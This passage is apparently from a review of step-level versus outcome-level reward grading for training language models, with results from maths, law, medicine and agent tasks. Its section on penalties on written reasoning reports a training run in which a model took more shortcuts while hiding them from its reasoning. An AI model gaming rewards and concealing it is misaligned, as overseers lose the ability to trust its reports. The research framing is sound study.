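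Their method, VeriGate, uses step grades only where answers provide no guidance. If some of the sampled responses to a problem are right and others wrong, VeriGate uses only the answers. If all of them are wrong, GRPO has no difference between answers to learn from, so VeriGate uses the PRM's grades. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all the responses were wrong for 46% of the problems in one training set at the start. Accuracy on grade-school maths was 72.1% with this rule and 67.7% when the PRM graded every problem. With the product reward, the same rule raised accuracy from 31.2% to 71.0%. VeriGate needs known answers, so it can't help with a research plan whose result may never be known.

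### When step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

Adding step rewards can change which behaviour earns the most, even if every grade is accurate. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state that adding them is safe exactly when, at every point in the task, any action that leads to the highest possible total of step rewards from then on also leads to the best possible final outcome. Otherwise, a model can maximise its step rewards and still do worse at the task. Because the condition concerns the total, a low score for a single good step does no harm if later rewards make up for it.

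The team tested this on a small artificial task. A model has to guess a hidden fact and can first spend a limited budget on tools that provide evidence. The task is simple enough to compute the best strategy exactly. A model trained on final results closely followed that strategy. One trained on the immediate progress from each tool call became short-sighted, choosing whatever seemed most useful at that moment.

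They then gave each action some credit for later progress, multiplying the credit by γ for every step of delay. With γ at 0.5 or below, the model was closer to the short-sighted strategy, and at 0.7 or above it was closer to the best one. At 0.95, none of the situations they checked violated the condition. They also found the contrast between outcome and one-step rewards in a small language model that read descriptions of the tools in plain English. The graders in these experiments followed fixed formulas, so a trained PRM with its own errors might behave differently.

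One way to satisfy the condition is potential-based shaping. The developer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, such as the estimated chance of success. The reward for each step is then

reward = outcome reward + Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

The outcome reward is 0 until the last step, and Φ must be 0 once the task has ended. (If training discounts later rewards by a factor β, the formula must multiply Φ(after the step) by β as well.) When the rewards for a whole attempt are added up, the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving

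total reward = outcome reward − Φ(start)

Every attempt at a task has the same Φ(start), so shaping cannot change which attempts are best.

In the refund example, let Φ be 0.2 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has found the order for the lamp, and 0.8 once it has also checked the return period.

| Attempt | Reward for each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the order, checks the period, refunds the lamp | +0.3, +0.3, +0.2 | 0.8 |
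| Finds the order, repeats the search, checks the period, refunds the lamp | +0.3, 0, +0.3, +0.2 | 0.8 |
| Finds the order, refunds the kettle | +0.3, −0.5 | −0.2 |

Success earns exactly 1 more than failure, as it would with outcome rewards alone. The agent gets feedback from its first step but gains nothing by repeating the search. If the developer instead gave a reward of 0.3 for every successful search, the agent could increase its total reward by repeating the search. OpenClaw-RL's PRM votes don't cancel in this way, so its formula doesn't rule out such behaviour.

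A poor estimate of Φ can slow learning but doesn't change which behaviour is best. Shaping still needs an outcome reward, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best behaviour. It has no effect if the developer adds up each attempt's rewards and compares only the totals, as in basic GRPO, because subtracting 0.2 from every total doesn't change the comparison. Shaping can therefore help only when training credits the steps separately.

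### Penalties on written reasoning

Even a well-designed reward for reasoning acts on what the model writes, which may differ from what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any released model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

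A rough calculation shows how misleading this could be. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and their number grew by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, there would be 126 at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Someone who relied on the written reasoning would conclude that the model was taking slightly fewer shortcuts, when it was taking about a quarter more.

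In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although both runs were small. The 11.2% at the start also shows that a model can leave shortcuts out of its reasoning without the penalty, which is consistent with Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025).

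Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, while a PRM usually rewards correct steps, but a PRM can create the same incentive. Suppose a model writes, "Exam questions like this are usually about heart attacks, so I'll choose that." A good grader gives this step a low score. The model can raise its reward either by reasoning from the patient's findings or by still guessing from the style of the question and writing a respectable explanation. If the two explanations look equally good, they get the same reward.

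### Grading the submitted argument

A developer can avoid much of this pressure by having the model produce two texts. The model first reasons privately, then writes an argument for someone else to read, such as advice to a doctor with supporting reasons. The grader sees only the argument and scores its steps.

With this arrangement, the model gains no direct reward for making its private reasoning look good, so that reasoning is more likely to reveal shortcuts and doubts. The model can also try an idea and drop it without losing points. Yeadon and colleagues count errors even in abandoned approaches, which would be a poor way to grade rough notes. The grader can hold the submitted argument to a stricter standard. For example, a hospital can require the argument to list the findings, name the dangerous alternatives and explain why the doctor can rule them out. The grader can then fairly count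 a missing check for dissection as a fault.

The main objection is that a good argument doesn't show how the model reached its conclusion. It may have guessed the diagnosis and then found reasons for it. This matters more when a developer wants to know whether the model will reason well about the next patient than it does in law, where a court judges whether an argument holds and not how the lawyer thought of it. The developer also gives up detailed feedback on the private reasoning, where the model works out much of its answer.

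The separation may also be incomplete. The same model writes both texts, so habits it learns for the submitted argument could spread to its private reasoning. PROSE can't show how much this matters, because Fan, Pu and colleagues switched off the separate thinking mode of their Qwen3 models and graded the only reasoning the models wrote.

Reviewers can read a model's private reasoning without grading it. If the model writes "I haven't checked for dissection" in that reasoning but states in its advice that dissection has been excluded, a reviewer can stop the advice before it reaches the doctor. But if the developer lowers the model's reward whenever a reviewer finds such a mismatch, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving its doubts out of its private reasoning.

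## Whether step grading beats outcome grading

Step grading could beat outcome grading at picking the best answer from a set of candidates (best-of-N selection), training better models, or finding unsound reasoning behind right answers. A grader can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, a grader that passes a lucky guess has succeeded at best-of-N selection, because the answer is right, but has failed to find the unsound reasoning behind it.

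### The first results in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues made an early comparison in 2022, on grade-school maths problems. Models trained with outcome feedback got about as many final answers right as models trained with step feedback, and needed less labelling. Getting the reasoning right as well required either step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. An outcome reward model (ORM) could serve this purpose because its scores tended to agree with human step labels, even though it was trained only on final answers.

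*Let's Verify Step by Step* came out a year later and favoured step grading more clearly. OpenAI's graders chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each competition problem, and the PRM picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for the ORM. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this gain was equivalent to about an eightfold increase in training compute. The two graders had been trained on different sets of solutions, so OpenAI also ran a smaller experiment that trained both on the same set, with labels from a large PRM instead of human annotators. Training on step labels again gave better results than training on outcome labels.

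### Choosing answers in law and other subjects

*VersaPRM* tested whether this advantage carries over to other subjects. Its test questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. The team compared a majority-voting baseline with weighted majority voting, in which each solution's vote counts in proportion to the lowest score VersaPRM gave any of its steps.

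On the 145 law questions, majority voting scored 35.9% and VersaPRM 43.9%, a gain of 7.9 points, which is 11 or 12 more right answers. The abstract compares this with a gain of 1.3 points for a mathematics PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but the detailed results list the 1.3 points under a different mathematics PRM, Math-Shepherd, and only 0.35 under Qwen's. Either way, the mathematics PRMs added little in law. VersaPRM's gain was also unusually large in law, compared with 4.3 points in philosophy, 2.1 in health and 1.5 in history.

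The step labels came from a larger Llama model that could see the right answer to each question. When the team checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of the solutions the model had labelled sound and 70% of those it had labelled faulty. When they withheld the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the model, agreement on the solutions labelled sound fell to 7%. The step labels may therefore depend a good deal on the outcome, but the experiment removed both aids at once, so it can't show how much the answer alone mattered.

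*ContextPRM* (2025) kept VersaPRM's training solutions but changed the labels and the input. It relabelled the solutions under a newer standard, based on breaks in the logic between consecutive steps, and found an error in a quarter of those labelled sound in VersaPRM's data. The PRM then graded each step using only the question and the previous step as context. In nine subjects far from mathematics, weighted voting with this PRM beat majority voting by an average of 6.5 points. VersaPRM gained 2.2 points in the same test, but its own paper reports 3.3 for these subjects, so the real gap between the two PRMs may be smaller.

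Each change alone added only about half a point to VersaPRM's score outside mathematics, so most of the gain came from combining them. In mathematics, the combination scored 2.2 points lower than VersaPRM. A grader with such a narrow view will also miss some conflicts between distant steps. For example, if step 2 establishes that a patient's kidneys are failing and step 6 orders a scan with contrast dye, the grader may not flag step 6.

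Both comparisons show that a PRM trained on several subjects can beat a vote. But a vote isn't an outcome grader, so neither comparison shows that the gain depended on step labels. An ORM trained on the same solutions might have beaten the vote by just as much.

### Four graders in 14 subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, ran that missing comparison. They used VersaPRM's solutions and step labels, built every grader on the same base model and trained four kinds:

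- **Discriminative ORM:** reads the whole solution and outputs one score.
- **Discriminative PRM:** outputs a score for each step, and the lowest counts.
- **Generative ORM:** writes out a check of the solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten checks.
- **Generative PRM:** writes a check that gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first wrong one, then gives the same kind of final answer.

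The graders chose among 16 solutions per question. The table shows the percentage of right answers for solutions from five models. The last column is the score a perfect grader would get.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
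| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The two discriminative graders are practically tied, so step labels gave no measurable gain over final-answer labels. VersaPRM's advantage over majority voting therefore probably doesn't depend on step labels. The generative ORM scored highest in every row, beating the next best type by about 3.6 points on average. The paper calls the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is a little harsh, since its average over the five rows is about the same as the discriminative graders'.

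The team also tested the graders on MedQA and on LEXAM, the Swiss law exams, without training them on either. Both generative graders clearly beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM beat the generative PRM on solutions from SmolLM3-3B and roughly matched it on those from Gemma-2-9B. The paper shows these results only in charts and leaves out the other three models because their solutions to these questions were worse than random guessing. With those models missing, the medical and legal evidence is much thinner than the evidence from the 14 subjects.

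In mathematics, the same team got a result closer to the older one. With human step labels from PRM800K, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, while the generative ORM finished slightly ahead of the generative PRM. A solution's ORM label was 1 only if human annotators had found every step correct, so the ORMs were trained on more than final answers. The experiment therefore compares one summary label per solution with a label for each step.

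The generative ORM took about 0.057 seconds per solution, roughly 100 times as long as either discriminative grader and nearly twice as long as the generative PRM. It is also told to verify the solution step by step, so its success doesn't justify ignoring the steps. It differs from the generative PRM in that only the final verdict had to be correct in its training data.

### Why the PRMs lost their advantage

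Lee, Lee and colleagues suggest three causes: noisy step labels, long traces and the filtering of training data.

People had labelled the steps in the mathematics data, but a model labelled those in the other subjects, and VersaPRM estimates that about a quarter of those solutions carried a wrong label. Outcome labels on multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a program can compare the letters. When the team deliberately flipped some of the human labels in the mathematics data, the discriminative PRM's performance fell sharply, while the generative PRM's fell less. The team then had a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabel the multi-subject data, but a formatting problem limited the replacement to about 60% of the labels. This raised the discriminative PRM's score from 65.6% to 66.6%, slightly above the discriminative ORM but still well below the generative ORM. Noisy labels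 seem to be part of the explanation, and better ones might restore a small advantage for step grading.

For long traces, the team offers a proof. If a PRM multiplies its step scores, the logarithm of the result is a sum, so the errors in the steps add up. Under the proof's assumptions,

expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here T is the number of steps and σ² is the average variance of the error in one step's log score. The term 2kρ allows for errors in nearby steps that partly cancel. Going from 5 steps to 20 makes this minimum four times as large. The corresponding limit on an ORM's error doesn't depend on T.

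The contrast is weaker than it looks. The ORM's limit stays constant because the proof assumes that the variance of its error stays below a fixed ceiling however long the solution is, but a long legal argument could well be harder for an ORM too. The proof also assumes that a right answer means every step was right, which is often untrue of real solutions. The data partly support the contrast. The team correlated the average length of solutions in each subject with each grader's gain over majority voting, and found −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the discriminative PRM, 0.32 for the discriminative ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.53 in either direction to stand out from chance, and only the generative PRM's is.

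The generative graders learn from checks written by a larger model, and the team filtered out any check whose verdicts disagreed with the labels. An ORM's check has to match one label, while a PRM's has to match the label of every step up to the first error. If the larger model agrees with each step label 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, a check of a sound 5-step solution passes the filter 59% of the time and a check of a sound 20-step solution 12% of the time. The generative PRM therefore trained mostly on short solutions and was tested on longer ones. It kept 28% of its checks, against 51% for the ORM, and ended up with 94,156 training examples to the ORM's 171,780.

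The team's attempt at a remedy counts against this explanation. They relaxed the filter to keep any PRM check of a wrong solution that found an error, wherever it was. The share of surviving checks rose to 46%, and the gap in length between training and test solutions shrank by a third. But the PRM's score rose by only about half a point, to 64.8%, when it needed to rise by more than five points to match the ORM.

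### The evidence side by side

The table below lists these results with the comparisons from law, medicine, data analysis and agent tasks. The step grader's result comes first, and results are percentages of right answers or completed tasks unless the table gives another scale.

| Use and task | Baseline | Source of step labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: law questions (*VersaPRM*) | Majority vote | Model that saw the right answer | 43.9 against 35.9 |
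| Selection: nine subjects far from maths (*ContextPRM*) | Majority vote | Model looking for breaks in logic | 6.5 points higher |
| Selection: 14 subjects, discriminative graders (Lee, Lee and colleagues) | ORM | Same labels as VersaPRM | 64.9 against 64.9 |
| Selection: 14 subjects, generative graders (Lee, Lee and colleagues) | ORM | Same labels as VersaPRM | 64.3 against 70.0 |
| Selection: Hong Kong judgments (LegalReasoner) | Grader of final judgments | GPT-4 and sampled continuations | 76.8 against about 74 to 75 |
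| Training: medical questions (FaithMed, 4B model) | Outcome rewards | Model applying a rubric | 61.2 against 56.5 |
| Training: medical questions (PROSE) | Majority-vote rewards | Med-PRM | 74.0 against 67.1 |
| Training: Korean judgments (LEGIT) | Rewards for the final order | Court's conclusion on each issue | 4.77 against 4.31 out of 10 |
| Training: data analysis (DataPRM) | Outcome rewards | PRM that can run code | 78.7 against a lower score shown only in a chart |
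| Training: search agents (Xu and colleagues, larger agent) | Outcome rewards | Trained PRM | 40.0 against 38.1 |
| Training: when to check a website (Di and colleagues) | Label for whether the check helped | Label for whether a check was due | Within 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Most of the training results favour step grading, but in most of them the step grader also had more information, as with LEGIT's rubric. FaithMed's grader judged how well the model used its documents, which is hard to tell from a right answer. It makes sense for a developer who already has the extra information to use it, but these experiments can't show whether the benefit came from the information or from attaching it to steps. FaithMed comes closest to separating the two, because a single rubric grade for the whole response barely helped. Di and colleagues' agent comparison is the best matched, and it found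 almost no difference, although both of its labels apply to single actions.

In selection, the outcome grader was sometimes the one with more training data. The generative ORM had nearly twice as many training examples as the generative PRM. The discriminative ORM and PRM were trained on the same solutions, and they tied even though the PRM also had step labels.

Weak baselines explain some of the largest gains. The baseline for VersaPRM and ContextPRM was a vote, which involves no grader, and the baseline for PROSE was rewards based on the model's own guesses. Against a trained outcome grader or a reward based on known answers, step grading's advantage ranged from about 5 points to none, and in one case step grading did clearly worse.

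The measure can also favour one grading method. The LEGIT score favours a model trained on issues, though that model also predicted more final orders correctly. The 14-subject comparison favours ORMs because it counts only right answers, which ORMs learn to predict. A PRM would lose a point for rejecting a correct answer reached by luck.

### Unsound reasoning behind right answers

One published training example for the generative ORM shows what this bias can do. The question is whether a shopper who sees a display case about to fall on a stranger has a legal duty to act. The solution correctly answers that she doesn't, but it also states that the "Good Samaritan" law protects people from liability for failing to help. The written check gives the usual rule, that such laws protect people who do help, and then approves the solution without mentioning the conflict. The filter kept this check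 because its "Yes" matched the right answer, so the ORM learned from an example that treats approving a false statement of law as correct.

Lee, Lee and colleagues also tested how well the graders could predict whether an answer was right, using solutions from *ProcessBench* that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. These make up about 15% of the set. The PRMs did badly, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. The ORMs did better. Their performance dropped when the team swapped the intermediate steps for steps from other solutions, so they weren't just recognising familiar answers.

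The team treats these solutions as cases where the model recovered from a mistake. Some probably are, but the definition also covers unnoticed mistakes that happened not to matter, like the two days in a day in the face-mask problem. A grader that rejects such a solution has found bad reasoning, but the rejection counts as an error if the grader's job is to predict whether the answer is right. A larger PRM may score lower here because it has learned to grade steps better.

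So the study's ranking doesn't apply to this third use of grading, and nobody has run an equally careful comparison for it. Outcome labels can help somewhat, since graders trained only on final verdicts also got better at finding the first wrong step. But an answer key doesn't record unsound reasons for rejecting wrong options, like those in the Spanish residency exam, so training a grader on the key would do little to help it detect them.

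### Why two legal studies disagree

Two legal studies seem to have conflicting findings on how closely outcomes follow reasoning. In LEGIT, models that handled the smaller issues well were much more likely to decide the larger ones correctly. In the European Court study, the quality of the analysis had almost no correlation with whether the prediction was correct (0.08).

The studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues, who built LEGIT, checked whether the model reached the court's conclusion on each sub-issue and then on the issue above it. The larger issue legally depends on its sub-issues, as in the insurance case, so a model that gets a sub-issue wrong will usually get the larger issue wrong too. Raina and colleagues asked law students how comprehensive each step was. An analysis can discuss every relevant consideration and still reach the wrong conclusion, especially on whether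 a restriction was necessary in a democratic society, where the Court has to weigh competing interests. Lee and colleagues had filtered most cases of that kind out of LEGIT.

They also differed greatly in how much their responses varied. LEGIT's responses came from 12 models, from small open ones to o3, and even the best model averaged only 5.71 out of 10. The European Court analyses all came from GPT-5.4, and their ratings and accuracy varied little between the three prompts. The overlap between the facts the model cited and those the Court cited, which doesn't depend on the students, varied just as little, at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.53.

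A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, across models of very different ability, good reasoning and correct results have a correlation of 0.5. In a group of responses with only 30% of that spread in quality, the standard correction for a narrow range gives a correlation of about 0.17. The average of the three students' ratings had a reliability of roughly 0.23, which would lower the correlation further, to about 0.08. The 0.5 is only an assumption, but the calculation shows that the European Court result is compatible with a strong link as well as with none.

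LEGIT's result also needs some caution. One model graded both the sub-issues and the issues above them, so a response that impressed it could have scored higher on both. Difficult cases also produce mistakes at every level. The pattern shows that good steps and good results go together in rule-bound cases, but it doesn't show how much improving the steps would improve the results.

### Whether outcome labels can be enough

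Theorists have asked how many outcome labels a developer needs to learn as much as from step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a developer with a fixed collection of attempts, each labelled only with its total reward. They assume that the total is the sum of hidden rewards for the steps. This is like working out shop prices from receipts that show only the items and the total. You can't learn much from one receipt, but if two receipts differ by a single loaf of bread, the difference between their totals is the price of the loaf.

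Their method searches a set of candidate reward models for the one whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. With high probability, its error in judging how well a new model would do is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M ÷ δ) ÷ n)

where n is the number of attempts, H the number of steps in each, M the number of candidate reward models and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures how much more often the new model would take some step, in some situation, than the attempts in the collection did. If the new model issues refunds ten times as often as the old attempts, C is at least 10. The bound grows with the length of the task, but only as a power of H, whereas earlier analyses allowed for exponential growth. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from the training algorithms.

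In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) show that when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, learning from outcome labels requires more attempts by a factor of H, the number of steps. No method can avoid this. A 20-step task would need about 20 times as many attempts, ignoring constants. Each attempt needs one label instead of 20, so the total number of labels is about the same. Outcome labelling would be better where attempts are cheap and expert time is expensive.

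The conclusion changes when a task succeeds only if every step does. For example, a combination lock with 20 two-position switches might open only if all 20 are right. A random attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, and a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about the combination. If someone marks each switch as right or wrong, one attempt is enough to work out the whole combination. Ren and Xie prove that in such tasks the number of attempts needed with outcome labels can double with every added step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly finds that when the model gathers its own attempts, the two kinds of label are almost equivalent under one set of conditions and exponentially far apart under another.

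Many professional tasks are a little like the lock. A legal claim fails if one element is missing, and a laboratory protocol can fail because of one wrong temperature. But a claim with three elements is like a very short lock, and a capable model doesn't guess at random. So step labels should matter most for long tasks that the model almost never completes.

Step scores based on sampled continuations usually estimate the chance of success after a step. Jia and colleagues also prove that using this chance as a reward can lead to poor behaviour, while the change in the chance is a safe reward if the estimates are accurate. For example, if a step lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.75, the usual score gives it a reward of 0.75. Using the change instead gives −0.15, which correctly penalises the step.

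C stays small only if different attempts pass through the same situations, as they might when agents use the same order system. In written reasoning, a language model's situation is usually the whole text so far, which two traces almost never share. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C can then grow as fast as in the older, exponential analyses.

The other limit is that all of these results are about earning a higher total reward in training, not about finding unsound reasoning. If a false step never changes the outcome, a developer could collect any number of outcome labels and still not learn that the step was false.
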